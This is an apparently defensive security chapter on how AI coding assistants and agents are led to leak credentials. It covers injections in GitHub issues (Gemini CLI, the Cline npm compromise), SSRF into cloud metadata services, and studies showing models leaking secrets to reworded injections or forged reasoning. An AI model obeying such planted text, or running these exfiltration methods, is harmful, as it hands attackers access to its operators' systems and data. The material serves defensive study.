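Google's advisory also credits Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security. Lisichkin's *My Agentic Trust Issues* (2026) shows how a public issue could have given an outsider control of Gemini CLI's own source code. SecurityWeek explains that these pipelines ran the harness in the mode that approves every tool call automatically, and that the harness ignored its list of permitted tools in that mode.

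Google fixed this, but only for projects whose settings used the list's current name. Lisichkin (2026) reports in *A WIF Of Fresh Access* that the job sorting Gemini CLI's issues still used an old name. The harness did not recognise that name, so it discarded the list and allowed every command.

The job also had access to Google Cloud through workload identity federation, in which GitHub confirms the job's identity and Google issues it a short-lived token. Google's *Use Gemini CLI Security Extension for GitHub PR reviews* teaches this method and describes its benefits over an API key. There was no permanent key to steal, but the sign-in step left a file on the runner, and anyone who had the file could obtain tokens until the job ended.

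Lisichkin first tried to make the model read the file and print it in the public log, but the token inside was more than 3,000 characters long, and the model stopped copying it correctly after about 900. He then found that the tool restrictions were not working, so injected text could make the assistant run a command that sent the whole file to an outside server, and the model did not have to copy the token.

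An attacker with the file could sign in as the job's service account, an account for software rather than a person. Google's setup script had allowed this account to impersonate every other service account in the same cloud project. One of them had Editor rights, which allow changes to most of a project's contents.

Lisichkin demonstrated this in a copy of Google's job, with the model's instructions loosened so that it would reliably attempt the command. His test shows what the configuration allowed, but not how often Gemini would have obeyed in the original job. A member of Google's bug-bounty team confirmed that the real account had permission to impersonate others.

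Google replied that the cloud project was a sandbox created for sorting Gemini CLI's issues. That limits what an attacker could have reached, but Google also gave the script to customers, whose projects may contain much more. Lisichkin reported the problem on June 11, 2026, and saw the main fixes by June 17. Google tightened the tool restrictions, hid the file from Gemini and removed the project-wide permission from the script. Customers who ran the old version should still check their accounts, because changing the script does not withdraw permissions it already granted.

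### Clinejection

Attackers have used weaknesses of this kind in real attacks. In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026) describes a flaw that could have let an attacker take over any project using Claude Code's GitHub pipeline, and says that attackers were already exploiting variants of the misconfigurations involved. The best-documented case concerns Cline, an open-source coding assistant with about 5 million installations.

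Cline's developers had added Claude to their pipeline to sort new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the job by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the weakness, explains in *Clinejection* that an injection in the issue's title could make Claude install a package containing the attacker's code. In Khan's tests on a copy of the project, Claude did so every time.

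The job's token could read Cline's code and edit issues but not change the code, and the only secret directly exposed was an Anthropic API key. However, the job shared a cache, a store of files kept to save time, with another job that published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker could push the genuine files out of the cache and replace them with altered ones. The nightly job would then run the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens, which could publish Cline's ordinary releases as well as the test versions.

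Khan and Saoud Rizwan of Cline give compatible accounts of the dates. Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026) gives most of the details about the npm token, which Cline used to publish its command-line program on npm, a large package registry.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 21, 2025 | Cline adds the assistant to its pipeline. |
| January 1, 2026 | Khan reports the weakness. He and another researcher later try other contacts without success. |
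| January 31 to February 3 | Nightly jobs fail in a way that suggests someone has tampered with the cache. |
| February 9 | Khan publishes his findings. Within 30 minutes, Cline removes the assistant and starts replacing its tokens, but it deletes the wrong npm token. |
| February 10 | An anonymous email tells Khan that the sender has working tokens for npm and for OpenVSX, a registry of editor extensions. Khan forwards the claim to Cline. |
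| February 11 | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old publishing tokens. |
| February 17, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Someone uses the old npm token to publish Cline 2.3.0. |
| February 17, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0, and revokes the correct token around the same time. |

These first-hand accounts establish that an intruder used the npm token. The unauthorised release contained the same program as the previous version, but one added package setting installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source assistant. Cline checked its source code and editor extensions and found no unauthorised changes or releases. It also says nobody accessed user data.

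The accounts do not establish how the intruder got the token. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have stolen it through the issue-sorting job. Khan considers that the most obvious route but says it is unclear what happened. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a later investigation, concludes that the attacker noticed Khan's test before he published it and then used the prompt injection. This is the most likely explanation, and it would also account for the failed nightly jobs.

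The damage was small. The security company StepSecurity estimated that people downloaded the release about 4,000 times, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The official advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), rates the severity as low. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs agreed, telling The Hacker News (2026) that the release installed OpenClaw without starting its background service. But the intruder could have used the same token to install malware instead, which could have searched those developers' computers for more credentials.

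### Controls for pipelines

Cline removed its issue-sorting assistant. A project that wants to keep one can limit who can start it. If Cline's assistant had accepted issues only from people who could already change the code, a stranger's issue would not have reached Claude, but the assistant could not have done its job of giving strangers a first response. A maintainer could instead read each issue and start the job by hand, though this takes time and the maintainer may miss hidden text.

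Strangers can keep using the service if the job that reads their issues is separate from the job that holds the keys. Ines could have the assistant read each issue in one job and choose a label from a fixed list, such as "maps" or "timetable". A second job, which holds the keys and contains no model, would check that the label is on the list and apply it. An attacker who completely controlled the first job could do little more to the project than mislabel an issue.

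The two jobs must not share anything that the first can alter and the second relies on. OpenAI's two passes shared a folder, and Cline's two jobs shared a cache. Cline has since stopped using caches in any job that handles publishing credentials. The reading job still needs access to a model, and the keys stolen from Claude and Gemini in Comment and Control provided that access. For this access, as for her map key, Ines could use a credential broker or a separate key with a low spending limit.

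Khan recommends removing the assistant's ability to run commands or write files, and Rizwan says any future automation at Cline will be read-only with no shell. These restrictions would have blocked the attack Khan demonstrated, but they are not enough by themselves, because Meged and Microsoft both found ways for an assistant to read credentials without changing anything. The job that runs the read-only assistant should therefore contain no important secrets, and ordinary software should check the assistant's output before publishing it.

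A fixed list of labels doesn't help if the assistant's task is to write code. In that case, a person has to review the pull request before any job with publishing keys uses it. The Ghostcommit researchers found that most accepted pull requests had no substantive review, which suggests that many projects would need to change their habits.

Narrow tokens limit the damage when the other controls fail. The job that reads Ines's issues needs no permission to change her code, and the job that publishes test versions should not be able to publish the real program. Khan suggests giving test versions their own package name and publisher. Cline's issue-sorting job had a narrow token, which stopped an attacker from changing the source code directly. The nightly job's tokens, however, were far too broad.

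Cline had also set up trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts a release from an approved job without a long-lived token. Plate (2026) explains that the intruder apparently got around this with an old one that still worked. Cline now publishes to npm only through the approved job. When it replaces a credential, it also tests the old one directly, because npm's management page had shown no active tokens while the stolen one still worked.

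## Cloud metadata services

Lisichkin's attack on Google's pipeline relied on a sign-in file that an earlier step had left on the runner. A machine rented from a cloud provider may not need such a file, because it can get temporary credentials from the provider's metadata service at any time. Outsiders cannot reach that service directly, but an assistant running on the machine may be able to reach it for them.

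### How a program gets its credentials

Suppose a lighthouse trust rents a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. A program on the machine saves each day's visitor numbers to AWS's online storage service, which must verify that the program is allowed to do so. The trust could copy a permanent key onto the machine, but staff would have to protect the key and remember to replace it. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* presents the metadata service as the solution, because it supplies temporary credentials that change often.

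The trust first assigns the machine a role, which is a named set of permissions. Google Cloud uses a service account for this, and Microsoft Azure uses a managed identity. The program then gets access in four steps.

1. It sends a web request to the metadata service, whose address is the same on every AWS machine.
2. The service replies with temporary credentials for the role.
3. The program uses them to sign a request to the storage service.
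4. The storage service checks what the role permits, then accepts or refuses the request.

When the credentials expire, the program requests new ones. Google Cloud and Azure work similarly, except that the metadata service returns a bearer token.

The service's address is link-local, meaning that it works only on the machine's own connection. Someone elsewhere who types it into a browser does not reach the trust's metadata service. Microsoft states that traffic between an Azure machine and its metadata service never leaves the host, the physical computer the machine runs on.

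This restriction also replaces a password. The program has no credential when it first requests one, so the service treats the fact that it is running on the machine as proof that it is entitled to one. Any other program on the machine qualifies in the same way, including one that an attacker controls.

### What each provider checks

An attacker outside the machine can try server-side request forgery (SSRF), which means making a server fetch an address the attacker cannot reach directly. Suppose the trust's website can import a photograph from any web address a visitor supplies. If the attacker supplies the metadata service's address, the website's server requests it and displays the reply.

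The first version of AWS's service answered any ordinary request to read data, so a forged request like this was enough to obtain the role's credentials. In 2019, AWS introduced a second version, in which a program must first send a PUT request, a less common type normally used to upload data, to get a session token that lasts up to six hours. The program must then include this token in every request for metadata or credentials. The token works only on the machine that requested it, whereas stolen role credentials often work from anywhere.

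AWS designed the parts of the second version for different attacks. A badly configured web application firewall, which filters traffic coming into a website, may pass an outsider's request to internal addresses. AWS found that the vast majority of these firewalls do not pass on PUT requests, which the second version requires for obtaining a session token. A reverse proxy, which receives requests on behalf of other servers, can have the same fault, but it normally adds a header (a labelled line sent with a web request) recording the original sender's address. The second version does not issue a session token if that header is present.

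The hop limit keeps the session token from leaving a machine that is misconfigured to forward network traffic. Every packet carries a counter, and each device that forwards the packet reduces the counter by one and discards the packet if the counter reaches zero. By default, AWS sets the counter to 1 on the reply that contains the session token, so the reply can reach a program on the machine but cannot travel any further.

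Google Cloud and Azure require a fixed header instead of a session token. Google Cloud's *View and query VM metadata* explains that the header shows the request was intentional, not sent by accident from an insecure source. Azure also rejects requests that contain the header proxies add. Requiring a fixed header stops an attacker who controls only the address, as in the photograph example. But AWS's analysis of SSRF flaws found many that also let the attacker set headers, and the required headers are public.

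AWS's session token is harder to obtain because the attacker has to send one type of request, read the reply and then send another. AWS says this stops the vast majority of SSRF attacks. An attack could still succeed through a feature that lets the attacker choose the request type and headers and then displays the replies.

| Service | What the caller must supply | Forged request, attacker controls only the address | Forged request, attacker also controls headers | Code on the machine |
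|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, first version | Nothing | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Google Cloud | A fixed header | Fails | Can succeed | Succeeds |
| Azure | A fixed header | Fails | Can succeed | Succeeds, unless the owner turns on an extra check |
| AWS, second version | A session token | Fails | Usually fails | Succeeds |

The metadata service's checks test how a request was made, and code on the machine can make the request exactly as the provider's documentation describes. If an injection gets an assistant to run such code, the service will respond as it would to any other program.

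According to Microsoft, Azure's Metadata Security Protocol uses a trusted component inside the machine to intercept each metadata request, identify the program that sent it and check that program against a list of permitted ones. This could stop an assistant's code from getting a token if the code runs separately from the permitted programs. It would be less useful if the harness needed a token itself and the assistant's code ran under the harness's identity.

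The hop limit can also restrict code in a container, because a container often has its own internal network, which adds a hop for the reply. This can break legitimate programs, and AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* warns of problems with a limit of 1 in containers. According to AWS's *IMDSv2*, machines that run the company's operating system Amazon Linux 2023 accept only the second version by default, but they have a hop limit of 2 so that containers can reach the service. An assistant's code interpreter often runs in a container, so it may be able to reach the service too.

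### Assistant features that fetch web addresses

Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets customers build their own assistants. A customer can define a topic, which is a set of phrases that trigger a response. The response can include a web request to an address the customer chooses. In 2024, researchers at the security company Tenable used this feature to reach Azure's metadata service, as they describe in *SSRFing the Web with the Help of Copilot Studio*.

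Copilot Studio blocked direct requests to the metadata address, so the researchers entered the address of their own server, which redirected the request to the metadata address. Copilot Studio followed the redirect without applying the block. Customers could also set headers, so the researchers could supply the one Azure requires. A flaw in how Copilot Studio handled those headers let them neutralise the proxy header that would have made Azure refuse the request.

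The reply appeared in the assistant's chat window. The researchers obtained a token for the managed identity of the Microsoft machine running Copilot Studio. They used it to find an internal database and the master keys that let them read and change its contents. The database accepted connections only from Microsoft's infrastructure, so they sent their requests through Copilot Studio, which was part of that infrastructure.

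Tenable tested several customer accounts and found no other customer's data immediately accessible, but customers shared the infrastructure, so tampering with it might have affected many of them. According to *Microsoft Copilot Studio SSRF*, Tenable reported the flaw on June 21, 2024, and Microsoft rated it critical. Microsoft later fixed all affected services, and customers did not have to do anything.

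In 2025, Jacob Krut, a security engineer at Open Security, found a very similar flaw in ChatGPT. People who build custom GPTs can define "actions" that contact outside services. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure* reports that OpenAI did not properly check the addresses these users supplied. Krut used a redirect to make OpenAI's servers contact Azure's metadata service. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Exploited Through SSRF Flaw in Custom GPT Actions* adds that the service first rejected his request because a required header was missing, but Krut added it through a setting intended for API keys. He then received a valid token for Azure's management API.

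OpenAI rated the flaw as high severity and quickly patched it. SecurityWeek reported that Krut could have used the token to access OpenAI's cloud infrastructure, but how much access depended on the identity's permissions, which are not public. The evidence of harm is stronger for Copilot Studio, where Tenable used the token and showed what it gave access to.

Both attacks exploited ordinary SSRF flaws and neither used prompt injection, although a headline about a ChatGPT or Copilot vulnerability can suggest otherwise. The researchers entered the addresses and headers in a settings page and did not have to deceive the model. Both flaws would therefore have remained open even if the model had refused every malicious instruction.

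Headlines can also confuse one product with another. In March 2025, ThaiCERT's *SSRF Vulnerability in Open-Source ChatGPT Developed by Chinese Developer Exploited in Attacks* (2025) reported real attempts to exploit CVE-2024-27564, an SSRF flaw in an independent open-source project, not in OpenAI's ChatGPT. The security company Veriti had counted 10,479 attempts in one week, all from a single internet address, but that figure does not measure thefts.

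An attacker can use prompt injection to carry out SSRF if the model chooses which address to fetch. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this in May 2025 with an assistant that could read news websites. A user asked it to read a "news" site that was actually a private server on the internal network, and the assistant's web reader fetched the page. The same method would probably obtain credentials from the first version of AWS's metadata service. It should fail against Google Cloud, Azure and AWS's second version if the model can choose only the address, because the web reader would not add the required header or session token.

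### Assistants that run code

The web reader was part of a larger test application that gave investment advice. Unit 42 built the application twice, once with CrewAI and once with AutoGen, both open-source frameworks, and carried out the same nine attacks on each version. The application also had a code interpreter that ran Python programs in a container to draw charts of the user's investments.

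In one direct prompt injection attack, the user's message made the assistant run code that requested a service-account token from Google Cloud's metadata service. The service's required header did not prevent this, because the code could include it. The assistant then showed the token to the user, who could use it to impersonate the assistant or its tools.

Unit 42 demonstrated the attack in a laboratory, against software its researchers had written, and doesn't give success rates. It stresses that neither framework was vulnerable. The fault was in how the application combined a model that can be misled with an interpreter that could reach the metadata service. The interpreter didn't need access to Google Cloud to draw charts, so the application would have worked just as well with the metadata service blocked.

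AWS sells a code interpreter as part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running assistants. Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* explains that customers can create an interpreter with its own role. Anyone allowed to submit code to that interpreter can then use the role's permissions, even if their own account has fewer. The interpreter is a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, but it accepts whole programs from the user instead of a file name.

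In *Sandboxed to Compromised*, Nigel Sood of Sonrai Security showed that code running in AgentCore's "sandbox" mode, which cut the interpreter off from most of the network, could still request the role's credentials from the metadata service. AWS rejected code that contained certain text associated with the service, but the same request was easy to write another way. The credentials came back as the program's normal output, so the attack needed no outside connection. Sood then used them from his own computer to reach AWS services that the interpreter could not contact.

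He submitted the code himself, without a model or a prompt injection. His result therefore shows what an attacker could get by making an assistant run code, but not how likely an assistant is to run it. AWS replied that access to the metadata service was expected behaviour and that customers were responsible for choosing suitable permissions. It did publish *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which warns that "any code or actor" inside the virtual machine can obtain the credentials, whatever the network mode.

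Unit 42 separately reported to AWS in November 2025 that AgentCore's metadata service did not require a session token. The researchers explain that this mattered in AgentCore Runtime, which runs the assistant's own program and is not meant to execute strangers' code. Without the token requirement, an attacker could use an SSRF flaw in that program to steal credentials. The researchers did not consider the missing requirement a vulnerability in itself in the Code Interpreter, because the arbitrary code it is meant to run can request a session token if it needs one.

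AWS changed the defaults on February 14, 2026. Newly deployed agents now accept only the second version of the protocol, and customers can turn off the first version for older agents. New Code Interpreter and Browser tools also accept only the second version in accounts that had never used these features, but in other accounts they still accept both by default. A later test on the technical blog haitmg.pl confirmed that the change has limits, since the sandbox refused a first-version request but gave a session token to code that asked for one.

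BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* describes the same weakness throughout the platform. One AWS permission lets its holder run commands with full administrative rights inside the machine that hosts a customer's assistant, and those commands can request the role's credentials without passing through the model or its safety filters. The attacker must already have an AWS identity with that permission, so the attack relies on excessive permissions, not prompt injection. AWS advises customers to grant the permission only to people who need to run commands directly.

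BeyondTrust also obtained credentials through AgentCore's Browser tool. An ordinary web page could not do this under the second version, which requires a PUT request, because browsers block such requests to another site unless that site allows them. The researchers controlled the browser from outside and could alter its requests after that check. An injection that only persuaded an assistant to open the metadata address in this browser should therefore fail. If the first version is still available, opening the address might be enough to put the credentials on the page, where the assistant could read them.

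### An assistant with a hostile tool

A company may also deploy an assistant that somebody else wrote, without checking its tools. Unit 42's *Double Agents* (2026) tested what such an assistant could take from Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for building and running AI applications. The researchers wrote an assistant with a tool that requested credentials from the metadata service, then deployed it themselves in a controlled environment. Whenever a user called the assistant, the tool returned a token for the service account that Google had assigned to the assistant.

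The tool was malicious from the start, so the attack did not depend on an error by the model. Google's default permissions let anyone holding the token read all the data in every storage bucket (a container for online files) in the customer's project. They could also download restricted software images from Google's own part of the platform and read deployment files that revealed details of Google's internal systems.

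Unit 42 also warned that the token's OAuth scopes covered services such as Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and that customers could not edit them. The scopes alone do not give access to data in these services. A scope sets the outer limit of what a token may be used for, but the service account also needs permission for the particular data, which Google does not grant by default. An administrator who later granted that permission might not realise that the scope was already in place.

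In response, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses and what they can do. It recommended that customers replace the default account with their own dedicated service account. It also confirmed that other controls would have prevented an attacker with the stolen identity from altering the software images that customers run. Google has since changed the deployment process, so the researchers' original code may no longer work, but Unit 42 reports no reduction in the default permissions.

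### Whether planted text could start the theft

None of these researchers used text planted by an outsider to obtain a cloud token. Unit 42's test of an investment assistant came closest, but the attacker was the user. For an outsider to succeed, the assistant would have to read the outsider's text and then run a command that requests the token, on a machine with a cloud role attached.

An experiment on cloud debugging suggests that this is possible with some models. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted instructions in the logs that assistants read when they investigate faults. An outsider can often get text into a log by entering something that causes an error, since programs commonly record the input that failed. Shah tested eight models on 32 attacks, with five trials of each. The test harness intercepted every command so that none ran.

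When Shah told the assistants to investigate and fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B issued the exact planted command in 86.2% of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Llama also issued dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs, which suggests that it treated almost any command in a log as something to run. When Shah told the assistants to report their findings without fixing anything, Llama's rate fell to 30.0% and no other model exceeded 2%.

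The commands covered several kinds of attack, so these rates do not measure how often a model would request a metadata token. A model might be more suspicious of that request than of a command that looks like a repair. Shah's assistants could also issue any command, unlike many real assistants. Still, a model that runs a stranger's commands on a cloud machine provides the step missing from Sonrai's demonstration.

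### What a stolen token can do

The stolen credentials give an attacker whatever access the role has. Suppose the lighthouse trust adds an assistant that runs code on a cloud machine to chart visitor numbers. The trust keeps donor records and website files in the same AWS account. An attacker gets the assistant to fetch the role's credentials and send them out.

| Role on the assistant's machine | What the attacker can do |
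|---|---|
| None | Nothing in the account, because the metadata service has no credentials to give |
| Read and write files in the visitor-numbers bucket | Copy the visitor numbers or replace them with false ones |
| Read every bucket in the account | Copy the donor records and website files too |
| Create machines and give them any role | Start a machine with a more powerful role and take that role's credentials |

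The second role follows the example in AWS's guidance for AgentCore. It permits reading and writing files but not listing them, so the attacker also needs to know the files' names, which is only a small obstacle if the names appear in the assistant's context. The third role is similar to the default access that Unit 42 found on Vertex AI. The fourth allows the kind of escalation BeyondTrust describes, in which the attacker creates a new resource and chooses its role.

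After the credentials expire, the attacker still has any files already copied and can get fresh credentials for as long as the assistant will run the code. With the fourth role, the attacker could also keep using the new machine.

AWS advises customers to give the machine's role no more permissions than the people who can use the assistant. Let *R* be the set of things the role may do and *U* the set of things a particular user may do. A dishonest user who steals the role's credentials gains

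*R* \ *U*,

which is everything the role may do that the user may not. If *R* is contained in *U*, the user gains nothing. A volunteer at the trust who may see the visitor numbers but not change them would gain access to the donor records under the third role. Under the second, the volunteer would gain only the ability to change the visitor numbers.

The rule does not protect against a stranger who uses indirect injection. The stranger has no permissions in the account, so *U* is empty and the stranger gains all of *R*. Even if every user were an administrator, the trust would still need to give the assistant a small role.

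### Blocking the service and limiting the role

Unit 42 recommends blocking the metadata address from the sandbox where the assistant's code runs. The block has to apply to the network connection itself. Copilot Studio checked the address the user entered but not where it redirected, and AgentCore checked a program's text but not what the program did when it ran. A network rule would stop the connection in either case, even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. A broader rule on outgoing traffic could also stop stolen data from leaving.

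The trust can block the metadata service and still produce its charts if the harness copies the visitor numbers into the sandbox before the code runs. Other tasks are harder because the code may need a cloud service. Sonrai suggests putting predictable operations in a separate function with its own permissions. The assistant could then ask for May's figures, and the function would fetch them without giving the sandbox a credential. The function should accept only a valid month, or injected text might make it fetch something else.

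Customers cannot install their own fixes inside AgentCore's managed machines, but they can create a Code Interpreter or Browser tool without a role. BeyondTrust recommends this whenever the work does not require AWS access, because the metadata service then has no role credentials to disclose. AgentCore Runtime always requires a role, so customers can only limit that role's permissions.

A dedicated identity keeps that role small as the organisation grows. If the trust used one service account for its website, payroll and charts, code in the chart assistant would also gain every permission added for payroll. To avoid this, Google recommends giving an assistant on Vertex AI its own account with only the permissions it needs. But the customer has to choose those permissions, and an administrator in a hurry may grant too many.

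Requiring the second version of AWS's metadata service is still worthwhile on machines that run web applications, even though it does not stop code on the machine from requesting credentials. AWS labels the role's credentials with the version of the metadata service that issued them. The trust could configure its storage service to reject credentials issued by the first version, so that credentials stolen through a simple forged request could not be used to read the donor records.

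### Noticing a request for a token

Google Cloud's Security Command Center, which reports possible attacks on a customer's systems, now has an alert called "AI Agent Anomalous Access to Metadata Service". According to Google Cloud, the alert detects attempts by an AI agent to fetch a service-account token. It identifies the agent and links to the relevant log. Google advises investigators to look for other alerts from around the same time, because the request may be malicious or just poor practice.

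Google rates the alert as low severity by default. This is reasonable because programs request tokens for legitimate reasons every day, but staff may not look at the alert promptly, and a thief can use a token within seconds. The alert does not block the request, so it is more useful for discovering a theft and limiting further damage than for preventing the first use. A company whose assistants have no reason to request tokens could treat the alert as urgent.

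Detection on AWS requires more preparation because, by default, AWS's activity log records the creation of a code interpreter but not the code that people later submit to it. BeyondTrust explains how to turn on fuller logs and search them for requests to the metadata service. Those logs can include the interpreter's replies, and so may contain the stolen credentials. Anyone who can read the logs could use the credentials until they expire, so access to the logs needs to be limited.

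After the theft, AWS records the attacker's actions under the interpreter's identity, and Sonrai warns that they can blend in with the interpreter's normal work. Giving the interpreter a dedicated identity makes the attacker's actions easier to notice. If the trust's chart assistant has an account that is used only to read visitor numbers, an attempt to open the donor records from that account is suspicious even when the storage service blocks it.

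## Whether a model can be relied on to keep a secret

A developer who leaves a key in an assistant's context, or in a file the assistant can open, is relying on the model to refuse injected instructions to reveal it. This has some basis, since developers train models to distrust instructions in web pages and tool results and can add an explicit rule against disclosure. In the Ghostcommit demonstration, the model refused to copy the secrets in Claude Code but complied in two other products.

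A developer who trusts a model to keep a credential secret assumes that the model will recognise when planted text would make it reveal the credential, apply its confidentiality rule to that request, and keep refusing when the attacker changes the wording. A product demonstration can show that a model sometimes fails, but usually not how often or why. Controlled experiments can test each assumption separately.

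### The same leak in plain and routine wording

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) put an invented secret in an assistant's context, along with a rule never to reveal it to the user or send it anywhere except one trusted address. The user asked for a summary of a web page, and the assistant responded with a single action, either a reply or a request to post data to an address. The tools only recorded these requests, so no data left the researchers' machine.

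Each trial used a clean version of the page and a poisoned one. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model kept the secret after reading the clean page and leaked it after reading the poisoned one. This excluded any model that would have posted the secret whichever version it read.

The first tests used ten classes of plainly worded attack, including direct orders, instructions hidden in the page's code, a false notice of a new policy and an urgent request from a supposed IT department. OpenAI's gpt-4o did not leak the secret in any of 200 trials. The smaller gpt-4o-mini leaked it in 10% of trials, all of them from one class of attack that succeeded every time. Llama 3.1 8B leaked it in 19.5%.

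The researchers then reworded the attack so that the page no longer seemed to ask for a disclosure. Some versions presented the secret as a routine part of handling the data, such as a checksum or a configuration setting. Others made the attacker's address resemble the trusted one. gpt-4o leaked the secret in 64 of 140 trials of the seven reworded versions, or about 46%. It never leaked the secret in 20 trials of a baseline request without the new framing, which brings the overall rate to 40%. Two versions worked every time and two never did.

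The first premise therefore failed for gpt-4o. In one version, its reply described posting the page's content to "the trusted collector" as if this were part of the summary task. A model can still recognise these attacks if it does nothing else. The researchers used gpt-4o-mini to check pages for instructions to disclose a secret, and it flagged all 80 poisoned pages and none of the clean ones. This perfect score is a best case, because the prompt specified which behaviours to look for.

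The result was similar for five of the six models tested. Google's Gemma 2 9B, for example, leaked in 22.0% of trials with plain wording and 86.2% with the reworded pages. Mistral 7B was the exception, at 26.0% and 27.5%. Different models also failed on different versions. The configuration-setting version worked every time on gpt-4o and never on gpt-4o-mini, so an attacker who doesn't know which model an assistant uses cannot be sure a given page will work.

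### Three wordings of one idea

Small changes in wording had a large effect. Rahman and Kim wrote five paraphrases of the checksum version and tried each one ten times on gpt-4o. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 52%. The researchers calculated that at least one of two randomly chosen wordings would succeed 82% of the time, and at least one of three would succeed 96% of the time.

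If every attempt had an independent 52% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.52)ᵏ,

which gives 52%, 77% and 89%. The published figures are higher because the attacker draws from a set of only five wordings and never uses the same one twice. Rahman and Kim give the average, range and spread of the five success rates. Rates of 100%, 100%, 60%, 0% and 0% would reproduce all of these figures and the published curve. With those rates, an attacker who first picked a wording that never works would have four left, with an average success rate of 65%. The second attempt would therefore have a better chance than the first.

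The same assumed rates show what would happen if the attacker kept repeating one wording.

| Attempts | A different wording each time (Rahman and Kim) | Independent attempts at 52% | The same wording each time (assumed rates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| 2 | 82% | 77% | 57% |
| 3 | 96% | 89% | 59% |

An attacker gains little by repeating a wording that has failed once, because it is probably one of the two that never work. For the same reason, a defender who tests one wording a thousand times learns very little about other wordings.

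The 96% figure measures how often three of these five paraphrases would include a success. It does not measure a stranger's chance of stealing a secret from any assistant in three attempts. Rahman and Kim chose the checksum version because it had already worked in all 20 earlier trials. When they paraphrased the configuration-setting version, which had also worked every time, the average success rate was only 14%.

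Inventing a new approach was harder still. The researchers wrote thirteen new pages, each using a different pretext, and expected some to work, but none succeeded in 130 trials. When they took a page that already worked and changed only what it called the secret, the model still leaked it in 10 of 40 trials with neutral names such as a request number. An attacker may therefore have trouble finding the first effective page, but can then adapt it easily, as can anyone who gets a copy. In this test, refusals did not always hold when the wording changed, contrary to the third premise.

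### What the confidentiality rule contributed

Rahman and Kim also repeated the tests without the confidentiality rule. The plain attacks still failed every time, so the rule was not necessary for gpt-4o to resist them. The reworded attacks succeeded in 38.1% of trials without the rule and 31.9% with it. This difference is too small to show that the rule helped, since two runs of the same test with the rule had produced rates of 40.0% and 31.9%.

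A more detailed rule worked much better. The researchers listed ways the model must not pass on the secret, such as encoding it or appending it to other data, and added that it must not do so "in any form". With this rule, gpt-4o did not leak the secret in any of 120 trials. When they kept the list but removed those three words, it leaked the secret in 39 of 80 trials.

Rahman and Kim regard the broad rule as brittle because it depends on the model recognizing that it covers each new phrasing. Their concern is reasonable, but they could not test it properly because the new pretexts they tried also failed against the original, weaker rule. A developer can add the broad wording with almost no effort. However, the secret in this experiment had no legitimate use. If an assistant has to send a key to a payment service, a rule against transmitting the key in any form would prevent that, and an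 attacker could imitate any exception made for the service.

The wording on the page mattered more than the original rule. When the researchers edited a working attack page to describe the secret as a credential, gpt-4o did not leak it in any of 20 trials.

Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, found similar caution about the word "password" in models' behavior. They used the AgentDojo benchmark to simulate a bank's assistant and planted instructions to email out personal data it had seen while working. The attacks succeeded in about 20% of cases across 16 user tasks and about 15% across a larger set of 48. An attack counted as successful if it obtained any of the requested data, such as a balance or an address.

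When the injected text asked for the password alone, only Llama 4 17B leaked it. When the text asked for the password and one other detail, GPT-3.5 Turbo also leaked the password, in 18.75% of tests. With two other details, four of the six models leaked it at least occasionally. GPT-3.5 Turbo was not one of them, which suggests that chance affected some of the results, since there were only 16 tasks. When the request did not include the password, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sent out personal data in 93% of tests.

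Both studies used old models, but their results suggest that a model is less likely to reveal a secret when the surrounding text identifies it as secret. Many credentials have no such label. A signed link to a private file looks like any other link, and a session identifier may look like an ordinary reference number.

### How a model judges who is speaking

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer an explanation for these failures in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They argue that the model judges where text came from mainly by how it sounds, which can override the harness's labels for the user's words, tool results and the model's own earlier reasoning.

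To test this, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The training examples put identical text under different labels, so the probe could learn only the differences the labels caused. They then took a conversation that included a model's reasoning and labelled all of it as the user's words. On average, the probe gave the reasoning an 85% probability of being the model's own, the same as with the correct label.

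They also tested whether this confusion could expose credentials. In the laboratory, they had an assistant with a command line and a .env file summarise a web page containing an injection. With an ordinary injection, which posed as a command from the user, most models uploaded the file in at most 2% of attempts, although gpt-oss-20b did so in 26%. When the researchers added text that imitated the model's own reasoning and justified the upload, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70%, depending on the model.

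In a related test with harmful chat requests, absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones. But when the researchers kept the argument and rewrote the forged reasoning in another style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

A further experiment used 1,000 attempts with the same theft command and varied the text around it. The success rate was 2% in the group of attempts where the probe rated the command least like the user's words, and 70% in the group where it rated the command most like them. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the surrounding text might also have made the model more compliant in some other way.

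Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist familiar attacks by memorising them and do not reliably distinguish instructions from data. Other results fit this view. He and colleagues found that many defences stopped almost all well-known injections but gave limited protection against text that resembled a routine workflow. Rahman and Kim tested SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to resist injection. It resisted a standard attack in all 20 trials but leaked the secret in 32.5% of trials with the reworded pages. Its developers had not trained it to run tools, so this test was harder than the use they designed it for.

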